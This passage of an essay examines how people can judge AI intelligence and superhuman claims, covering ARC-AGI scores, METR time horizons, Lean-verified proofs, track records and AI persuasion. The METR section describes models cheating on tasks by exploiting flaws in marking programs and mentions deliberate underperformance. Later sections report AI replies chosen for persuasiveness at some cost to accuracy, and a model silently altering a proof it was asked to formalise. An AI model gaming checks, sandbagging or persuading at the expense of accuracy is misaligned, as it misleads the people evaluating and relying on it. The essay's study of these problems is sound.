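Insa-Cabrera and colleagues "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", so they infer from its matching the university's staff that the test was not general enough. Q-learning served as a weak control, like ELIZA in the Turing tests, and its result means that a good score on this test is almost no evidence of human-level ability. The researchers suspect that the environments were the problem. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and what someone learned in one network was of little use in the next, so people could not benefit from their ability to deal with others or build on earlier knowledge.

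The trial was too small to show that people and the program performed equally well, and it did not test the adaptive version. But it does show that a test with a respectable mathematical basis can fail to measure what people mean by intelligence. Ordinary IQ tests have a similar problem with machines. Hernández-Orallo had earlier devised letter puzzles, such as "a, d, g, j", whose complexity he could calculate, and people's scores on them correlated strongly with their IQs. Other researchers then showed that fairly simple programs could do reasonably well on typical IQ tests. A test that ranks people sensibly may therefore be useless for placing people and machines on the same scale.

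### Learning from a few examples

The comparison with Q-learning was also unequal in preparation. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, running 1,000 practice sessions with each, and chose settings that worked well. The people had only read the instructions, although they had decades of experience with games and puzzles.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first learned more efficiently. Roughly, a system's intelligence rises with the skill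 it reaches and with how different the tasks are from anything it has met, and falls with the built-in knowledge and experience it needed.

Chollet's exact formula uses program lengths much as Legg and Hutter's does, so it is also impossible to compute. His practical version is a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, every input grid might contain several shapes and every output grid only the largest. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new grid, with every square correct. The rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and every puzzle has a different rule. This limits how much a solver can gain from specialist knowledge.

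Testing a system on new problems does not fully control for experience. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, giving it extensive practice with that kind of puzzle even though each one in the test is new. As Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin observe, an influential benchmark may come to measure familiarity with its structure.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has responded by making harder versions. The second version requires solvers to combine several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition, which limited computing resources, scored 24%. The commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, then repeatedly check and improve it. These figures are now old, but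 they show that a score can depend on the software around the model and how much is spent, as well as on the model.

### From half a per cent to 99.9%

The third version replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the player has to explore, work out the goal, plan, and remember. The scoring accounts for how many actions the player needs, so that ARC Prize can compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

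Counting actions matters because a machine can try far more of them than a person would. In an early preview with six games, systems had eight hours for three private games and could take ten steps a second, or up to 96,000 steps per game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. With that many steps, a system could complete some levels by searching persistently, without understanding much about the game.

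People can solve all the environments in the released version of ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. An April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), changed the best score to 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. The same model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, so a model can be nearly perfect at one kind of new puzzle and much weaker at another.

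Then, on 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, manages its record of what has happened and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives 62.7% for a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's model. The 99.9% came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

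The lower figure is better for comparing models, because the others did not have OpenAI's features. The higher one is probably a better guide to what Astra can do under suitable conditions, much as Kandula's cube revealed more than the sticks had. A harness that only helps a model keep track of earlier moves is like a pencil and paper, but if it also contained a strategy for exploring games, some of the credit would belong to the programmers. A judge cannot tell from the percentage alone which kind of harness was used.

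### Eleven hours or 270

The same difficulty affects one of the most widely quoted measures in AI, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

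In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model can cheat on a programming task, for instance, by exploiting a flaw in the marking program so that a useless solution passes.

No way of counting these attempts is clearly right. Treating them as failures lowers the estimate, perhaps too far, because the model might have managed some of the tasks without cheating. Treating them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out could also skew the estimate, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard, which would leave an unusually easy set. METR had also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current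 tasks. Only the lowest of the three estimates is below that limit, and METR did not regard any of the June figures as robust.

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three came from the same model and the same tasks. To choose between them, a judge has to read what the model did in each attempt, checking successes as closely as failures because an undetected cheat looks like a success. The judge should also ask whether the model was trying, because one that deliberately underperformed would get too low a horizon no matter how METR counted the cheating.

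### Whether such scores establish general intelligence

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published the 99.9% score but said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Its caution is consistent with what Chollet suggested in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version: people would know general intelligence had arrived when they could no longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a perfect score on one set of games would not be enough unless ARC Prize's researchers also tried and failed to write a fourth version.

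In a *Nature* comment published before ARC-AGI-3, Chen and colleagues based their verdict on how wide a range of things models could already do, and how well. The scores of 0.50% in March need not have worried someone who accepts this approach, because clearly intelligent people are very bad at some things that others find easy. For the same reason, the score of 99.9% in September adds only a little to their case.

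The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with them. He has long argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do well on problems that resemble their training material and badly on ones that differ from it. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was a general intelligence, as the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in *AGI has arrived*. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is evidence against a strong version of his view, that such systems cannot cope with unfamiliar games at all. A weaker version could still be true if developers spent the six months after the launch training their models on games of this type. Outsiders can't easily find out whether they did.

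Much of the disagreement is about how much learning efficiency should count. A model's need for vastly more text than any person could read matters a great deal on Chollet's definition, but not if general intelligence means being able to do most of what people can do. Supporters of Chen and colleagues can reply that people also start with an advantage, since millions of years of evolution shaped their brains. Chollet's supporters can answer that people learn chess and programming quickly even though evolution gave them no practice at either.

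A more informative experiment would give Astra a new kind of task that no developer had prepared for and that people find as easy as the ARC-AGI-3 games, then count the attempts it needed. If Astra learned about as fast as people, training on the ARC-AGI-3 format would no longer be a good explanation for its success. A poor result would suggest that the 99.9% reflected a narrower ability, provided the harness suited the new task.

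### Models that question one another

Any fixed set of problems eventually becomes familiar. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, avoid this by having AI models test each other in an extended version of Turing's game. Model B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or model A told to imitate B. Model A passes if B identifies its partner correctly at most slightly more than half the time.

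Nine models played 2,160 games. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted Gemini 3.1 Pro as a copy of itself after Gemini admitted that an earlier answer had been a performance. Each model's overall score averages how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. These scores put the models in nearly the same order as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a standard ranking based on conventional tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.97.

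This is surprising for a game of imitation, since conversation tests with human judges reveal little about capability. One likely reason is that the models asked harder questions. About 63% of the conversations included a question on a subject such as science, mathematics, logic or coding, while people in recent Turing tests rarely asked about logic or mathematics. But 88% also included questions about style or identity. When the experimenters told three leading models to ignore such cues, most results stayed much the same, though some changed when Claude was the judge.

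The close match is partly due to the choice of models, which ranged from the best available to a small one that was far behind, so almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. The overall score also doesn't show how much a model's performance can differ between roles. GPT-5.4 fooled the other models in 91% of its games as an imitator, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time.

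A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a model that asks its partner for a password that only its own copies have. No imitator, however capable, could pass without first questioning a copy to get the password. When they allowed such a meeting beforehand, Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus went from easy to detect to almost undetectable, but some other imitations got worse, perhaps because the imitators exaggerated what they had just seen.

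The results depended heavily on which model was judging. Claude Opus identified Gemini's imitation 40% of the time with one question and 90% of the time with three or more. Gemini nearly always fooled Ministral 8B, the weakest of the nine models, however many questions Ministral asked. In a smaller trial, a model judged how well others could imitate each other. Claude's verdicts put the models in a clear order, but those of the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B did not distinguish between them.

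## Judging an ability greater than one's own

When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B judged how well other models could imitate one another, they missed differences that a stronger model detected. People may be in the same position when they judge a system more capable than they are. In an early statement of this difficulty, Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates asks how someone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The questioner would have to judge whether the man's statements about health and disease were true and his treatments right, which only a doctor can do. Socrates concludes that only a craftsman can recognise another in the same craft.

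If judging an ability requires having it, no human could recognise superhuman ability in anything. But people who know no medicine often manage to avoid quacks, so they must rely on something besides medical knowledge.

### What a layman can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layman might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He is mainly concerned with choosing between two experts who disagree, but the list also applies to a single AI.

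Several of these help less when a system surpasses every human expert. A layman usually cannot tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, or how well they support the conclusion. Credentials are a problem because examiners award them for mastering what the examiners already know. Bias is easier to spot. Goldman cites a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A company that announces its own AI's discovery has a similar interest, which is a reason to trust the announcement less but does not show how capable the AI is.

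Other experts' agreement with an expert adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had her claim been false. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims in her field and 20% of false ones, so that her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Agreement from an equally reliable, independent expert would raise the ratio to 16, but agreement from a disciple who repeats everything she says would leave it at 4. Goldman shows that the same is true of a disciple who repeats her only sometimes, if he is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right. A judge who consults three copies of the same model may therefore have little more than one opinion.

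Goldman thinks track records may be a layman's best evidence. This seems to bring back Socrates' problem, since judging whether an expert's past answers were right would take expertise. Goldman replies that a layman may be unable to judge a statement now but able to check it easily later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have said whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. Similarly, someone who couldn't have repaired an air conditioner can tell that it works again.

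These predictions are also hard to get right by luck. A total solar eclipse reaches any given place about once in 375 years on average, so a guess at the day of the next one has roughly a 1 in 137,000 chance of being right. By comparison, a guess at whether a share price will rise or fall is right about half the time.

A track record can still mislead a judge who sees only part of it. In an old swindle, a man writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct forecasts and may pay for the eleventh. The judge therefore needs to know about all the predictions, including the ones that failed.

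### Predicting the winner

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that a weak chess player cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Anyone who could always predict them could play as well as Kasparov by making the predicted moves. But the weak player can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster, and this prediction gives content to the belief that Kasparov is stronger. Anyone who knows the rules can check the prediction by seeing who won, even without the expertise to judge the moves.

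DeepMind's program AlphaGo gave a famous demonstration in March 2016, when it played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players would hardly ever have put one at that stage. The move astonished professional commentators, and some first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the commentators came to admire the move.

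The win does not prove that move 37 was good, since a strong player can win despite a bad move. Strangeness is not a sign of depth either. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that also looked like mistakes. This time they were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust odd-looking moves would have misjudged them. AlphaGo's 4–1 win in the match was much better evidence of its strength than anyone's opinion of a single move.

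A spectator can use this method only if the activity has a winner. Go has rules for deciding one, and most work does not.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A judge can sometimes check a single answer without waiting for a track record. Suppose the question is which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633. A person who tries the prime numbers in order from 2 will fail 23 times before reaching 89, but if told that the answer is 89 and 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence much easier to check than to find.

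Factoring a number takes more work than checking the factors, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. An ordinary computer can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second. The person checking does not need to know how the researchers found the factors, or to trust them.

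Factoring offers an answer to Socrates, because a judge can catch a pretender's wrong factors by multiplying them. But the judge has to choose the number, since anyone can multiply two primes in private and then pretend to have factored the result.

### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no known certificate of this kind. A prover can show that two networks of points and lines have the same structure by listing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. But nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of networks with different structures. A judge who tried every way of matching 20 points with 20 others would check about 2.4 × 10^18 possibilities.

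An interactive proof with secret coin tosses gets round this. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one for networks in 1986. In a small example, network A joins four points in a chain, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and network B is a star, with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, gets A, and renumbers its points at random, which gives the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. The prover sees only these lines. No point has more than two of them, so the network cannot be the star, and the prover correctly answers "A".

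Now suppose the prover is lying, and B is another chain, with lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. After random renumbering, every possible chain is equally likely to have come from A or B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds. The verifier could have compared these four-point networks directly, but the probability is the same for networks too large to compare by hand.

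In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method can check every claim that a computer could settle using a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim.) Under his theorem, IP = PSPACE, the verifier needs only to be fast and ask random questions, provided the prover is powerful enough. For example, someone who could never find the winning strategy from a given position in the board game Hex could still become almost certain that the first player has one, on a board of any size.

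The main technique turns a claim into a formula and tests the formula at random points. Take g(x, y) = x + y − xy, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 3 when x and y are each set to 0 or 1 in all four possible ways. The verifier could add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be about 10^30 of them. Instead, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
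2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The formula gives 8, so the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 8. It sends g(7, y), which is 7 − 6y. The verifier checks that 7 and 1 add up to 8.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and works out g(7, 5) from the original formula. The answer is −23, which agrees with 7 − 6y.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this one meets the true formula, x + 1, only at 0. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover must defend another false claim, and in the last step the verifier calculates the true value independently. The prover's chance of cheating successfully is at most about 2 in 101, and the verifier can make it as small as they like by drawing random numbers from a wider range.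 Shamir extended a method of this kind to claims such as "for every move by Black, White has a reply that wins".

The claim has to be precise because, in the last step, the verifier must calculate a value from the claim itself. The verifier couldn't do this with "this treaty would make war less likely". The theorem also doesn't supply a prover, and the prover may need far more computing power than anyone has.

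### Superhuman ability by text message

Suppose a stranger texts a judge, claiming to be an AI far more capable than any human. The judge cannot see where the messages come from and wants to know whether the claim is true.

Speed is the easiest thing to test. The judge writes several new paragraphs and sends them all at once with 40 questions about them. Suppose 10,000 words of sensible answers arrive 30 seconds later. A person typing 40 words a minute would produce 20 words in that time, so it would take 500 typists to write the answers, even if they spent no time reading the questions. Nobody could have prepared the answers in advance, because the paragraphs are new.

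Hard calculations rule out less. The judge might choose 412 and ask the stranger to square it, subtract 17, and keep doing the same to each result. The first result is 169,727, and the fourth has 42 digits. No person could work this out in a second without help, but a free computer program could, so a correct answer shows only that the stranger has a computer.

Ordinary chatbots can pass both tests, so the messages may come from a public chatbot or from a person copying its answers. To find evidence of greater ability, the judge should first give the problems to the best public models and keep only those the models can't solve. This uses public models as a control, much as experimenters used ELIZA, so the test has to become harder whenever public models improve.

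Advance predictions can show abilities that public models lack, provided nobody can alter the predictions afterwards. If revealing them early would affect events, the system can first publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. When it later reveals the predictions, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. But the swindler with 1,024 letters could publish 1,024 fingerprints and reveal only the prediction that came true, so the judge has to agree with the system in advance how many predictions there will be.

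### Who did the work

A correct answer does not show who or what produced it. The factors of a huge number are correct whether they come from a brilliant AI, a secret team of mathematicians or a quantum computer that can do little else. This matters if the judge wants to credit the AI with the ability to find the factors, rather than just use them.

Christopher Columbus's prediction of a lunar eclipse is an example of a borrowed answer. In 1504 he was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had stopped supplying his crew with food. He warned them that his god would darken the moon, and the eclipse followed. The prediction was right and anyone could check it, but Columbus had taken it from an almanac. The islanders therefore had good evidence that somebody could predict eclipses, but very little that Columbus could.

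Similarly, in October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers that were already published. This was useful because Bloom had missed them, but it was evidence of skill in searching rather than in proving.

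One precaution is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. Eleven mathematicians did this in early 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). This made correct answers harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review.

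To rule out a hidden person, someone independent has to run the system, record everything it receives, and control its connections. Asking new questions is not enough, because even Shieber's six-line program could pass on somebody else's answers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, mathematicians had to apply these distinctions to a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had proved that it could, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

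OpenAI published the proof as an ordinary paper and as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Finding the proof took about 88 hours, with some 10,000 copies of the model working at once in the successful group, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. The Lean version is a certificate, so anyone can download the code and run the check again. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that nobody therefore has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

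Lean verifies that the theorem written in the code follows from the rules of mathematics, but it can't verify that this is the theorem people wanted to prove. If the code described the fluid wrongly, Lean might accept a correct proof about something else. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, comparing the theorem in the code with the intended one is the crucial part of the checking that humans still have to do.

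The written paper needs separate checking. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factors and produced a valid Lean proof. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but a user could easily have thought it had confirmed the false argument.

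When Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Lean code with its paper, they found mismatches there too. In one step, the paper states that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain quantity, while the corresponding Lean result requires five and so proves less. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper needs ordinary peer review because Lean has checked a different argument, but they do not say the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

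Lean also cannot show how much of the achievement belongs to the AI. OpenAI staff chose the problems, moved copies of the model onto Navier–Stokes after an encouraging result on a related problem, and passed useful ideas from one group to another. The copies could read a stored version of the internet. The mathematical approach owed much to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years without AI.

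There was also a dispute about more recent work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been studying closely related equations with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Checking the proof could not settle this question, because that would take records of what the model learned from and what it received during the project.

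### Certifying a proof that nobody understands

A later case shows how thorough the checking can be. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and said he had not yet mastered parts of the argument.

Specialists certified the proof within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem in the library. Several independent programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s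 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that these programs ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This is a sensible precaution when no person has read the millions of lines of code.

Five physicists did something similar for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said they were satisfied, but added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

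These judges only had to understand the question, not the answer as Socrates assumed, because a machine checked the proof. They still needed expertise, since a layman could not tell whether a formal statement about the zeta function is the Riemann hypothesis, but they needed much less than finding the proof would take.

The result may not be beyond human ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, at least one person could do without AI what Alpöge and Claude did together. Alpöge also contributed substantially. Hindustan Times's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, before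 Claude "far outpaced" him.

### Hundreds of results at once

Judging is harder when results arrive faster than people can examine them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written arguments.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's account credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate because it includes only the problems found by then. Andrew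 Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Bad writing made some manuscripts hard to judge. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a reasonable way to treat most unsolicited proofs, but it could mean rejecting a correct one. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof from his work with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", yet the pair later had a Lean-verified proof. An AI judge may not do better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, only for the model to dismiss at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination".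 Without a Lean proof or a careful human review, a reader cannot tell whether the weaker model had caught an error or failed to follow a correct argument.

The collection is also weaker evidence of the model's general ability than its size suggests. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This selection doesn't make any valid proof less impressive, but someone who wants to know how likely the model is to solve the next problem also needs the failures. OpenAI released statistics on how many problems it had tried, but Sutherland wants it to publish the problems that the model could not solve, which would show what kinds of mathematics are difficult for the model.

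### Credit for a laboratory discovery

Biologists can repeat an experiment, but they have no equivalent of Lean. A company might announce that its AI has discovered a new enzyme system, and a university group might reply that the group had already studied the system for years and had told the AI its findings.

Other laboratories could test whether the enzymes do what the company says, but their results would be the same whether the AI had worked out the mechanism from raw data or had put together what the university researchers told it. To find out which, a judge would need the full record of the exchanges, to see which ideas were already in the material the AI received. The judge could also give the same raw data to a copy of the AI that had never had access to the researchers' conclusions. If the copy reached the same finding, that would be good evidence that the AI could have made the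 discovery itself, although the researchers could still claim to have made it first.

### Advice with no quick check

People may want a superhuman adviser most for decisions about strategy or policy, where these methods work badly. Suppose an AI advises a coastal city to abandon one district to the sea and spend the money on protecting another. No certificate shows that this advice is right, and the result may take 40 years to appear. Even then, nobody will see what would have happened if the city had done the opposite. The protected district may stay dry because the plan was excellent or because the storms were mild.

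Track records build up slowly in such work. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a 90% chance that it is right only half the time. If the adviser gets 60 out of 100 questions right, the likelihood ratio is about 7.5, which raises the judge's 10% to about 45%. If it gets 6 out of 10 right, the ratio is only about 1.2, which raises the 10% to about 12%. A city makes very few decisions as large as abandoning a district, so it could learn little about its adviser even over a century.

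The record of human experts gives little reason to trust reputation instead. In an article for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes the sceptics' view that famous pundits may be less reliable because the media favour those who cater to popular prejudices. He tested this in a study described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over two decades. On average the experts did worse than simple rules such as extending recent trends, and the better-known ones tended to be less accurate.

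The city can judge the AI better by asking for predictions that it can check sooner. The AI might forecast next year's highest tide, the cost of the first kilometre of sea wall, and how many families will accept an offer to move. A hundred such forecasts would show whether the AI understands tides, builders and residents better than the city's own staff do. If it does badly, the city has good reason to doubt the larger plan. Even if it does well, the city still has to assume that skill at forecasting one year ahead extends to 40 years. The forecasts also wouldn't settle which district ought to be saved, because that depends partly on how the residents weigh their homes against the cost.

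## What being persuaded by an AI shows

The city's staff may find the AI's plan convincing long before they can check any of its forecasts. The AI answers every objection they raise, gives detailed accounts of the district's history and explains why the alternatives are worse. After a week, they are sure the plan is right. How much their certainty should count as evidence depends on how sure they would have been if the plan had been bad.

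### Convincing the judge either way

A more persuasive adviser can provide weaker evidence that a plan is good if it convinces people of bad plans almost as often as good ones. Suppose the AI would convince the staff of 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. If the staff initially thought there was a 50% chance that the plan was good, being convinced should raise this only to about 51%. A less persuasive adviser might convince them of 70% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. That ratio is 3.5, which should raise the 50% to about 78%.

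This is hard for the staff to accept, because they feel almost certain that the plan is good. But they would have felt the same about a bad plan. To arrive at 51%, they have to treat their conviction like the reading of a gauge that nearly always shows "good".

A ratio near 1 isn't evidence that the plan is bad either, so the staff should go back to the 50% they started with. Rejecting whatever a persuasive AI recommends is also a mistake, because the AI would have argued just as well for a good plan.

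The same reasoning applies when an AI persuades a judge of something about itself, such as that it is honest, that it understands what it says, or that it is cleverer than any human. If a dishonest system could have argued just as convincingly that it was honest, the judge has learned nothing about whether this one is honest.

If the AI recommends only plans it believes are good, and is usually right about them, then its recommendation is evidence that a plan is good, whether or not anyone finds the argument convincing. But the staff would first need a reason to think that the AI is honest and well informed, and its eloquence doesn't give them one. Experimenters can separate the effect of the AI's argument from the evidence its recommendation provides by choosing at random which side it argues for.

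### Evidence chosen by an advocate

An AI can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose a firm offers to build the city's sea wall, and the city wants to know whether the firm is good, satisfying 80% of its customers, or mediocre, satisfying 50%. If the city picked ten former customers at random and all ten were satisfied, the likelihood ratio would be (0.8/0.5)^10, or about 110, in favour of the firm being good.

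Now suppose the firm's AI supplies testimonials from ten satisfied customers, chosen from the 200 customers the firm has had. A good firm would have about 160 satisfied customers to choose from, and a mediocre one about 100. Either could easily find ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even though every testimonial is genuine.

The city can recover some of the lost evidence by asking to contact all 200 customers. It can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. If the AI can't produce an eleventh satisfied customer, the firm probably has many unhappy ones. This works only if the city knows roughly how much evidence exists, and it may not know which studies of coastal flooding the AI read and left out. An opponent that had read them could point out the omission, which is one reason to have two AIs argue opposite sides.

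AI also makes it easy to select replies for their persuasiveness. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. For two openly available Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Human advocates also choose their words carefully, but they can't draft and test a dozen complete answers each time they speak.

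### Outarguing champions

If an AI could convince people of anything, their agreement would be no evidence for its claims, but it would still show that the AI had a remarkable ability. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this ability in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with someone arguing for it. They were not told whether this was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

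The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's opinions on average, compared with that unrelated chat, and how much more the AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Change of opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
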